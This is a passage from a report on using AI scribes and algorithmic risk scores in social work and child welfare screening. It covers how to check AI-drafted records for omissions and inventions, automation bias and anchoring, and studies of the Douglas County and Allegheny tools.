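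The study may understate what AI can now do. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the researchers used a small version that could run on a local computer without sending families' data elsewhere. They had also removed people's names, so the model often could not tell whether the right parent had done an activity. A newer model with access to the names would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

A better model would not settle every disagreement, however. In one case, the plan told the agency to help two separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself, which was not part of her job. The researchers' colleagues at the agency thought managers might consider these notes irrelevant to the plan, while frontline staff might see the mediation as part of building a relationship with the family. The study does not report how often two caseworkers would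 agree on the labels, so it is hard to judge how far 0.40 falls below normal human agreement.

Plans also become outdated. In the longest cases, the proportion of notes relevant to the plan fell during the second half as new problems appeared. For example, a parent who was supposed to spend more time with a child might be under house arrest and unable to visit. A summary organised around the plan could describe every goal accurately but leave out the arrest.

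### Why omissions are harder to catch than inventions

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than invented statements. She can check each statement in the draft against the source and delete any she can't find support for. But to be sure of finding an omission, she has to go through the whole source, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

Reading the source takes much more effort than reading only the draft. An hour's conversation may contain about 9,000 words, while the draft may run to 600. The long Canadian cases averaged 59 notes of about 280 words each, or roughly 16,600 words per file, and the longest averaged nearly 30,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need over an hour for a typical long file and about two hours for one of the longest.

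A social worker's memory of a visit is a weak safeguard against omissions in an AI-written note, because a well-organised draft makes it easy to remember only the subjects it covers. An invented mention of suicide would startle her, but she is less likely to notice that the draft leaves out a remark about a grandfather starting to sleep in the children's room, particularly if she has made three other visits that day.

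A scribe can also leave out the non-verbal cues that BASW tells social workers to watch for. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in California, said in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) that his scribe was bad at picking up emotional tone. He said the way manic patients speak matters more than what they say.

Sampling can help with a long file. In the example with 40 relevant notes, the caseworker could read 10 of the 38 notes that the model did not flag, chosen at random. She would have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six it missed, which would show her that she should not rely on the model's selection. On average, though, she would find fewer than two of the six. If she found any and the decision was serious, she would need to read the rest.

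### Checking a draft step by step

Suppose a social worker visits Mr Hughes, who is 81, to assess how much help he needs at home. His wife joins the conversation, and an AI scribe records it. Before opening the scribe's draft, the social worker lists what she expects it to cover, using her own notes and the questions on the assessment form.

She then marks every statement in the draft that could affect the decision, which here means those about falls, medication, washing, risk and what Mrs Hughes does for her husband. She can ignore a description of his garden unless it affects his care. She also needs to check names and dates, even when they seem minor, because other officials may copy them into later documents.

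For each marked statement, the social worker finds the passage in the recording. She can use the transcript to locate it quickly, but listening matters because speech recognition can introduce mistakes before the scribe starts summarising. Andrews points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike, and confusing them can reverse the meaning. Speech-to-text software can also insert words nobody spoke. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes possible harms ranging from an untrue list of prescriptions in a patient's notes to false statements in a courtroom transcript. If the council deletes its recordings after a few days, the social worker has to make this check before then.

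If the draft summarises a file, she traces each statement to its original document, as the social worker did in Maya's case, and checks whether several notes share one source. Five notes that mention a drinking problem may all come from one telephone call, and a summary can make them look like five separate pieces of evidence.

Next, the social worker checks for omissions. She compares the draft with the list she wrote beforehand and looks for anything each person said that the draft leaves out. She looks particularly for disagreement, since a summary can easily merge two conflicting accounts into one. She also adds what she saw. For a file summary, she reads the first referral and the most recent notes in full, then searches the rest for names, hospitals and events that could change the decision.

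She then separates what people said from what anyone concluded. She quotes important remarks, names the speaker, and writes her professional analysis herself in a different part of the record. This would have made the mistake about the doll easier to see, because the account of what happened would have been separate from the claim that the parents were providing well for their child.

The table shows how these checks change Mr Hughes's record.

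| Draft | Recording or file | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| "Mr Hughes has had no recent falls." | He says no, and his wife adds, "Apart from the bath." | Mr Hughes said he had not fallen. Mrs Hughes said he had fallen in the bath. I still need the date and any injuries. |
| "He manages his medication independently." | "I take them when she puts them out." | Mrs Hughes puts out his tablets and he takes them. |
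| "He reports low mood and thoughts of self-harm." | He says he is "fed up" with being indoors. Nobody mentions self-harm. | He said he was "fed up" with being indoors. |
| "His wife is a supportive carer." | She says she has not slept through the night since March. | Mrs Hughes said she had not slept through the night since March. I have offered her an assessment of her own needs. |
| Nothing about fire risk | A neighbour's call in June, recorded on the file, reported a pan left burning. | On 4 June, a neighbour reported a burning pan. Mr Hughes said he did not remember it. |

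Only the statement about self-harm was a complete invention. The other four errors would have made Mr Hughes seem safer and more independent than he was, and the council might have funded too little care. The neighbour's call also meant that the social worker had to ask Mr Hughes a further question, which she could do only because she had gone back to the file.

After making the corrections, she rereads the whole record for contradictions. She may have corrected the sentence about falls but left a closing line that says he is "steady on his feet".

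A full check like this makes sense for a court report, a care assessment or a decision to close a child protection case. A record of a routine team meeting may need only a check of names, dates and agreed actions. But an official may later rely on that record in a more serious decision, so anyone who uses a fact from an old AI-drafted note in this way should trace it back to its source first. The time this takes across a service, and who pays for it, depend on the employer.

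### Marking AI-drafted text

The finished record should state that AI drafted it. A useful label includes the tool's name, the sections it drafted, who checked them, when, and against which source. A judge can learn very little from "AI-assisted" alone, because it could mean that AI corrected the spelling or that it drafted most of the risk assessment.

Dumfries and Galloway Council's practice shows why AI-written notes need a label. Stephen Morgan, its head of social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every note from their AI scribe and take responsibility for it. Managers also check that the records are personal to the child or family and do not look AI-generated. These steps should improve the records, but they also remove the kind of stylistic clue that alerted the lawyer in Victoria. Without a label, a later reader would not know to check the note for typical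 AI errors. Bruff wants decision-makers to identify AI-drafted records more easily, partly because courts may rely on them.

Labelling a record as AI-written could make a court too suspicious of it even when it is accurate. The label could also become so common that nobody reads it. Stating what the social worker checked helps with both problems, because the court can see whether she compared the important statements with the recording or only read the draft.

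The public's preference for a human check, described earlier, comes from an experiment in which Meers and colleagues asked carers in England to consider one of three versions of a care needs assessment. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool produced a summary, but only one mentioned that a social worker checked it. The checked AI summary scored higher than manual notes on transparency and on whether the person had given enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on whether the service treated them as a person. The scenario did not specify how thorough the check was, and the carers might have been less positive about a quick skim.

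### Where a scribe should stay off

The councils in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study disagreed about where AI scribes are acceptable. Some banned them from statutory work, meaning the duties a council has by law, while others wanted staff to use them there. Some police forces banned them from meetings with social workers and children because they doubted the tools' accuracy. Health services have their own lists of approved tools, so a social worker at a joint meeting may not be allowed to use her usual one.

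A ban keeps AI errors out of records that may lead to a child's removal, but it also leaves staff with some of the heaviest paperwork without AI's help. Dumfries and Galloway began its pilot in adult support and protection because the work was statutory and complex and the team had many vacancies. Parker also argues that AI notes, responsibly used, may be as good as, or better than, an overstretched social worker's. In the medical test that TechTarget reports, the clinicians' notes were better, but they were not written under the pressure of a full caseload. A trial comparing checked AI drafts with social workers' ordinary notes would give councils a better basis for a ban or a wider rollout.

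Even an accurate tool can be unsuitable for a particular conversation. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that children disliked the recorder because it reminded them of police interviews. Others would not use one with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, in case it distressed them. If a child stops talking when the recorder comes out, the draft may accurately record a conversation in which the child disclosed nothing. The social worker would learn more by switching the recorder off and writing notes afterwards.

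## Forming a judgement before seeing the AI output

An agency can show a practitioner the AI output before she has a view of the case, after she has committed to one, or only when she asks for it. If the output comes first, a hotline worker may see a score of 17 while the caller is still explaining what happened. If her own judgement comes first, she takes the call, reads the family's history and writes down whether she would investigate before opening the score. If the score appears only on request, she may close an easy case without looking at it. The same choice applies to AI-drafted assessments. A social worker can correct the draft, or write her own conclusions first and then see where the draft differs.

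Seeing the output first is fastest and gives the tool the most influence, which is an advantage when the tool is usually right. Showing the output only on request spares practitioners advice they don't need, but they are least likely to ask when they feel sure, and some of those who feel sure will be wrong. Judging first takes longer but leaves a record of what the practitioner thought without the tool, which the other two arrangements don't reliably do.

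### How an early number affects later judgement

Anchoring is the tendency for a number or claim that someone meets early to influence their later estimates, even after they have seen better evidence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an online experiment, with 312 recruits, in which an anchor came either before or after the information people needed for an estimate. The researchers measured its influence with an index:

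|estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

The index runs from 0, where the estimate equals the anchor, to 1, where it equals the true value. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. With a true value of 100 and an anchor of 40, those averages correspond to estimates of about 71 and 81. The later anchor therefore still had some influence, but less. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages imply about 0.8, so the direction of the result is safer to rely on than its size. The participants were also members of the public, with no professional knowledge to set against the anchor.

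Professional knowledge only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A hospital might soon stop using a tool that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, but rarer mistakes could be even harder to notice.

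*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar advantage for more senior radiology trainees, whose odds of automation bias were about one-eleventh those of junior trainees, although the sample was small. Practice with the tool may help less. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

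Text can anchor a reader even if it contains no numbers. If a draft begins "Mrs Shaw has adjusted well since her husband died", a social worker may read the unopened post in the next paragraph as untidiness. People defer more to an output that is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The effect may therefore be stronger for a long file.

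AI suggestions during an interview can also change what the practitioner finds out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while doctors were questioning patients, and reported a sign of over-reliance. A social worker whose tablet prompts her to ask about alcohol may run out of time to ask about rent arrears.

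### Do officials defer to algorithms?

The radiology experiments don't show whether people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared the two in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers using performance predictions that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the predictions and others that a human expert had.

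Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias. But they tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert, so their test would not detect poor reviewers who accept bad advice as readily from one as from the other.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This selective adherence undermines the hope that a neutral score will correct decision-makers' bias.

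The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials unusually alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested, so the result is weak evidence about how officials behave when there has been no recent scandal. The OECD still lists both biases as risks for civil servants that need more research.

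Judging first cannot prevent selective adherence, the tendency to follow AI advice when it matches a stereotype, because the stereotype may already have shaped the first judgement. But if a caseworker writes down her reasons before seeing the score, a colleague can see when she had little evidence.

### Experiments with committing to an answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to stop people automatically agreeing with an AI. They showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. The rest used one of three designs that forced a pause: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button to see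 it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

On questions the AI got wrong, people working without AI still identified the right ingredient in 49 per cent of answers, compared with only 8 per cent for people given an immediate, explained suggestion. The designs with a pause raised this to 27 per cent, still far below the result without AI. The pause did not reduce accuracy over all the questions, including those the AI got right, which was 57 per cent with a pause, 56 per cent with an immediate suggestion and 42 per cent without AI.

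The experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a simple delay, though people often cite it as a reason to require commitment. The three designs with a pause did not differ significantly from one another. On average, people who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from the pause, so it may be least helpful to the reviewers who most need it.

More recent experiments have tested professionals working with language models. In *From Tool to Teammate*, American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's opinion first. The other answered first, then received the model's opinion and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone.

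That result weakens any claim that one order is always best. But a written medical case has a known diagnosis and contains all the information the model needs. A hotline worker who adopts a score too early may miss information the tool never had.

People who judge first can still take advice into account. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an initial assessment and then saw an AI recommendation. They gave the two roughly equal weight in their final assessments, slightly favouring their own view, and anchored more strongly on the AI under time pressure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a forecasting task. After making a first forecast, participants gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 to advice from a personal AI assistant or a human expert. At a weight of 0.65, someone who first guessed 40 and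 was then advised 60 would settle on 53. A second measure of reliance gave lower figures, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert.

The form of the AI's help may matter as much as its timing. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help with identifying which legal provision a piece of online content had broken. "Evaluative" AI presents evidence for and against possible answers instead of recommending one. When the AI made a near-miss error, this approach raised accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with an ordinary recommendation and explanation.

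*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a tool that helped reviewers check court claims that the other side had not answered. In 204 paired comparisons, the tool's citations and analysis raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by over a quarter. The reviewers could check the tool's answers against the court papers, which a hotline worker cannot do with a score.

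Some evidence also suggests that the order may not matter much. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received an AI-written assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of specialists who had not received one (p = 0.81). That test would detect a general habit of copying, but it could miss a doctor whom the assessment misled in a few cases. The specialists also met their patients and could ask their own questions, which gave them a chance to correct a bad first impression that someone deciding from a file does not have.

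### The Douglas County screening meetings

The fullest account of practitioners opening a score after discussing the case comes from Douglas County, Colorado. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers screened 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The transcripts are valuable because most research on these tools relies on interviews or on decisions examined after the event.

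The county's tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, uses 460 items from child welfare and public benefits records. Like Allegheny's, it predicts placement outside the home within two years and produces a score from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had a less than 5 per cent chance of placement, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35 per cent chance.

In a randomised trial, the county gave some teams access to the score and withheld it from others. Every team first read the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed whether to investigate. The county told teams with access to open the score only after that discussion and to take it into account in their final decision. A referral took about 12 minutes on average, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the report and just under three on the first discussion.

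When a score matched the team's decision, team members welcomed it and moved on. One said it "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question such a score. Scores in the middle of the range got little attention. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores "useless". The screen also showed the placement rate for each score, which would have helped the teams interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score itself.

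Caseworkers put the most effort into scores that surprised them, usually to explain why the tool was wrong. They objected that it relied too heavily on the past. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. They also suspected that it gave too much weight to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking. In one case, the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks, and the team thought the score was high "probably because of the alcohol".

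They also objected that the tool lacked context. Its data did not show that a family was already seeing a social worker, or that the child was staying with a new step-parent rather than the biological parent whose history was on file. Caseworkers also judged how far to trust the person who made the report, and doubted some adults who were divorcing.

Some of these objections were sound. The score did leave out the current allegation, and one caseworker was right to say that an injury to a child justified an investigation whatever the score. Other objections were based on misunderstandings of the tool. Caseworkers often assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score, although the model did not use them. All had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials.

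The teams also applied their objections unevenly. If a score is unreliable because it does not account for this week's injury, it is just as unreliable when it matches the team's judgement. Objecting only after a disagreement protects the team's first decision from challenge without testing whether it was right.

Eiermann and colleagues then used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an investigation changed with each extra point of score. Scores did not significantly predict decisions (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise. Compared with a child scoring 1, a child scoring 20 could plausibly have had anything from 0.15 to 3 times the odds of an investigation.

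The lack of a link suggests that caseworkers and the model were assessing different things. The model estimated the chance of placement over two years, while the team considered whether this report justified a visit. The lack of a link does not by itself prove that teams ignored the score, just as agreement with a score does not prove reliance on it.

The transcripts are better evidence that scores had little influence. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team was about to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty about a child's lacerations more seriously. In the other, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable, and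 the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. Only some of the 207 referrals had a score, so the share of scored referrals in which a high score changed the decision was higher than two in 207, but still low.

Both changed decisions led to more checking, which fits the risk aversion suggested by the wider trial. Eiermann and colleagues did not establish whether these two decisions, or the many unchanged ones, were correct.

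The study covered only one county, which had recently adopted the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. It also did not compare opening the score last with opening it first. Opening it last may explain why the scores had so little effect, but so may the poor training or the habit of deciding by consensus.

### What independence costs

The Douglas County teams formed their own views, as an agency would want, but then made almost no use of a tool the county had paid for. This would have protected families from the tool's errors if it was worse than the caseworkers, but children would have lost the benefit of any warnings about dangers the caseworkers missed.

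Part of the contrast with the forecasting experiment arises because a forecaster can move an estimate from 40 to 53, while a screening team must either investigate or not. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a child is in danger, and a high score raises this to 30 per cent. If the team investigates only above 40 per cent, its decision stays the same even though the score influenced its thinking. An agency that records only decisions will miss this influence, but could detect it by also recording the team's confidence before and after seeing the score.

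Teams also have a social reason to stick to their first judgement. Once four people have agreed aloud to close a case, a member who wants to reopen it has to disagree with three colleagues as well as her own earlier view.

Simply giving the score more weight cannot be the remedy. Suppose a score supports the opposite decision to the team's in 100 cases, and the team is right in 60 of them. The team would make 40 mistakes by always keeping its own decision and 60 by always following the score. A second look at these cases would reduce the mistakes from 40 to 25 if it found the right answer three times in four, but would increase them to 50 if it did no better than a coin toss.

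A second look therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. People in the experiments Green surveyed often misjudged this, so asking the same reviewer to reconsider the same facts may achieve little. The second look needs to include something new, such as a phone call, an older record or a colleague who has not yet taken a position.

### A procedure for judging first

Before seeing the score, the practitioner or team writes down a provisional decision, the main reason for it, how confident they are and why they are that confident. A colleague can check "confident, because the school nurse examined him this morning" but not "confident, no real concerns". This takes a minute or two, and the software should not show the score until the entry is complete.

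The team also writes down the score it expects. Douglas County's caseworkers guessed scores as a game. Once, somebody guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, and decided to "stick with 8". When the gap is that large, the team should recheck the family's history. The team may have overlooked a series of earlier reports, or the model may have used the record of someone who no longer lives in the home.

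Next, the software shows the score and what it means. "In the past, 35 in 100 children with this score entered care within two years" is harder to misread than a dial pointing to 20. The team then compares the result with its first view, using rules the agency has set in advance. The cut-offs below are only examples, and each agency would have to choose its own.

| Written first view | Score of 1–4 | Score of 5–16 | Score of 17–20 |
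|---|---|---|---|
| Close, with a well-supported reason | Close | Close | Second look |
| Close, but unsure | Make one more call, then decide | Make one more call, then decide | Second look |
| Investigate, but unsure | Second look | Investigate | Investigate |
| Investigate, with a well-supported reason | Investigate | Investigate | Investigate |

The rules deliberately treat low and high scores differently. A low score never delays an investigation that the team has good reason to start, because it may reflect only a lack of records. If the score is very high, the team must always take a second look before closing the case, however confident they are, because in Douglas County it was the confident teams that explained scores away.

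A colleague who was not in the meeting should carry out the second look. She reads the report and the history and forms her own view before seeing the team's decision or the score, because they may anchor her judgement. She then obtains at least one piece of information the team did not have. If nothing new is available in time, she records that.

Finally, the team records its decision and whether the score changed that decision, the team's confidence in it, or the next step. For example, a screener might still close the case but ring the school in a fortnight because of the score. A count of overrides would not include this effect.

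Staff need enough time to follow the procedure. If 100 referrals a week led to 12 second looks of 20 minutes each, the county would need four extra staff hours a week. If they led to 60, it would need 20 hours, and colleagues would probably start to approve first decisions without reading the file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on decision tools, while having to answer to other people reduced it. A written reason that a colleague will read may therefore help more than a tick box.

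The agency must also make clear that a second look is not a reprimand. At one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a case "because of the score". If staff expect to be overruled in this way, some will write first views that match the score they predict, and the record will no longer show independent judgement.

For an AI-drafted assessment, the first view can be much shorter. After a visit, the social worker writes two or three sentences on what the person most needs, what worries her and what she is unsure about, then opens the draft. If its conclusions differ from hers, she goes back to the recording or rings the person. The tool can find documents and put them in date order before she has decided anything, as long as it doesn't show its own conclusions until she has written hers.

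Benefit flags are harder to handle this way, because the officer receives a claim only after the system has flagged it, and she knows this. The agency can still withhold the risk level and the reason for the flag until she has read the claim and written down what, if anything, looks wrong. It can also mix a few randomly chosen, unflagged claims into her queue without marking them, so that she cannot be sure whether any given claim was flagged. These extra claims should get only a check of the papers unless the officer finds a problem, because an honest claimant should not have to produce bank statements just to keep an officer's judgement independent.

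## Deciding when a risk score and the practitioner disagree

A practitioner who writes down her own view before opening the score will sometimes find that the two conflict. She may want to close a report about a family that scores 19, or investigate one that scores 2. She needs to know what the score means before she can choose well.

### What a score of 20 means

In the Douglas County figures from Eiermann and colleagues, even children with the top score of 20 had only a 35 per cent chance of being removed from home within two years. A team that treated a 20 as a near-certain removal would be wrong about roughly 65 in every 100 of these children.

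Risk doesn't rise evenly with the score. In the Colorado county studied in *Better Together*, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 per cent, a score of 15 meant 14 per cent, and the maximum score of 20 meant 48 per cent. A score of 15 is three-quarters of the maximum but carries less than a third of the risk. The top score also meant something different in each county, so a social worker who moves from one to the other has to learn the scale again.

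These percentages come from past cases. Developers trained the Douglas County model on Denver-area records that did not include Douglas County. The county's investigation rate then fell by 8 to 10 per cent between 2020 and 2025. If an agency now removes fewer children than it used to, the percentage on the screen will be too high until someone recalculates it.

The 65 children who stay at home are not all false positives. An investigation is a much smaller step than a removal, and a family may need a visit even if no court would remove the child. Some of the 65 may have stayed at home because a visit led to help. Others needed no visit, and practitioners cannot use the score to distinguish between the two groups.

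Some Allegheny staff pointed out that removal is also only a stand-in for harm. One screener in the GroupLens study said police sometimes take custody of a child who refuses to go home after a conflict with a parent, and the court then has to place the child somewhere. Another said the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, because nobody else can remove a child.

Still, the score carries information about harm. In *Better Together*, children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds doctors associate with maltreatment, although the developers had not used hospital records to build the model. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand research centre that built both Colorado tools, reports in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) that it validated the Douglas County score against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents.

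Because the scores don't take the new report into account, staff in the county in *Better Together* trained on two examples. In one, a child with no history with the agency may get a low score, but state law still requires an investigation if the report clearly alleges sexual abuse. In the other, a child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new report describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect.

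A screener also needs to know which event the score predicts. Until November 2018, Allegheny's tool calculated one score for the risk that the child would enter foster care after an investigation and another for the risk that someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. The screen showed only the higher score, so a 17 could mean only that someone would probably report the child again.

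### When Allegheny's screeners saw wrong scores

For about a year and a half after the Allegheny tool launched in August 2016, a fault caused it to give screeners some incorrect scores. Database searches sometimes returned a zero when the family did have a record, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Deliberately creating such errors to study them would be unethical.

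In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. They excluded families with an open investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate, leaving 11,802 referrals.

The tool did influence which referrals screeners sent for investigation, although the overall share stayed at around 45 per cent. Among children whose correct score for removal was 18 or more, the share rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent afterwards. The screen labelled scores in this range "mandatory", which meant that only a supervisor could close the case.

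Staff were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong. They investigated 57 per cent of the referrals labelled mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 66 per cent of all referrals labelled mandatory. They did even better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60 per cent of referrals, compared with around 30 per cent of others in that range. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of these underscored referrals, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

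It is less reassuring that staff still investigated 57 per cent of the families whom the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but the label may also have swayed staff. Below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners discounted scores that were too high. Screeners seem to have been better at compensating for scores that were too low than for ones that were too high.

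The study compares screeners' decisions with the corrected score, not with what happened to the children. Their decisions matched the corrected score better than the faulty one, which is encouraging only if the corrected score was a good guide. The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because screeners could open the county's databases and find the records that the tool had counted as zero. Checking the databases would not have exposed the fault if the model had instead given a correct record too much weight. The screeners had also learned to read the records before the tool existed, and a screener who has always had a score might not do as well.

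### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

The GroupLens study estimated what would have happened if Allegheny County had decided by score alone. The researchers assumed the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and close every other case. They compared the results with what screeners and supervisors actually decided between August 2016 and May 2018.

Shortly before publication, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations. The corrected figures cover only referrals in which staff had a choice.

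| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff using the score had a much smaller gap than the score alone would have produced, but almost the same gap as before the tool was introduced. These figures are therefore little evidence that the score made decisions more equal.

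The simulated rule would also have led to investigations of more families. The published figures imply that it would have covered about 59 per cent of the Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47 per cent. This difference does not explain the whole result, because a stricter rule covering only the cases labelled mandatory would still have left a gap of 11.7 points (32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children).

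A smaller gap does not prove that staff made better decisions. Tossing a coin for every family would have left almost no gap. Some of the difference in scores may reflect real differences in need, and some may reflect bias in who gets reported or which records the county holds. We would need to know whether staff closed the right cases to tell whether the overrides were good.

The study could not settle that. It counted an investigation as correct if the child entered care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a closure as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff using it were right for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the score and 50.4 per cent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate. Any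 such comparison is difficult because an investigation can lead to a removal, and nobody knows what would have happened to the same child after the opposite decision.

Interviews and observations at the hotline suggest why staff narrowed the racial gap. Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. Black families in the county had more such contact on average, so correcting these scores would reduce the gap even if nobody intended to. One supervisor called the reduction "not the intention, just the outcome", but some of her colleagues deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported.

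In one case the researchers watched, a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a child in juvenile custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the risk score was 20. The screener wanted to close the referral because investigating the home would not help a child who was already locked up. This is a good reason if no other child lives there.

Another screener recommended an investigation despite a middling score of 11. A friend had reported a single mother for using drugs and neglecting her four children. The screener based her decision on the drug allegation, the younger children's ages, a truancy report the month before and concerns about the children's teeth. She would have closed the case if there had been only one or two of these concerns.

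Both studies used data from the first version of the tool. Allegheny replaced it in November 2018 with a version that drops benefits records and adds birth records. The county was still using that version in 2022.

### A trial that followed children into hospital

Allegheny introduced its score for all discretionary referrals at once, so nobody can compare similar families with and without it over the same period. *Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomised trial that allows such a comparison. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly determined, for each household, whether screening teams could see a score. The trial covered 4,681 children, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

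The teams usually had about five members. They heard the new report read aloud, opened the score if it was available, and then talked until they agreed on what to do. Their notes mention the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then looked at hospital records from the whole state, which neither the screening teams nor the tool's developers controlled. There were 16.6 injury admissions per 100 children without the score and about 3.4 fewer with it, a drop of 21 per cent. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068). The published standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about seven fewer admissions per 100 children to a very slight increase.

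They also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them also pointed to less harm, though the weakest result had a p-value of 0.100. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent, but they had not planned that test either. They found no clear change in removals or repeat reports, and the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

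The trial is good evidence that a score can help, but a second trial with the same index would make the case much stronger. The study is part of a research programme led by two of the people behind the Allegheny tool, so replication by an unconnected team would be particularly useful.

The benefit came from teams with the score choosing different families to investigate, which matters for handling disagreements. These teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found an injury in about 11 per cent of the children they investigated, compared with 6 per cent when teams had no score. The children whose cases the teams with the score closed had somewhat less harm afterwards, although this difference was less certain.

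The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they talked about. They mentioned siblings or custody more often and used more words about time, such as "new" and "previous". Nearly all the reduction in harm came from harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the history.

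Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, so this result needs repeating in a county with more Black families.

### Why the Douglas County trial looks different

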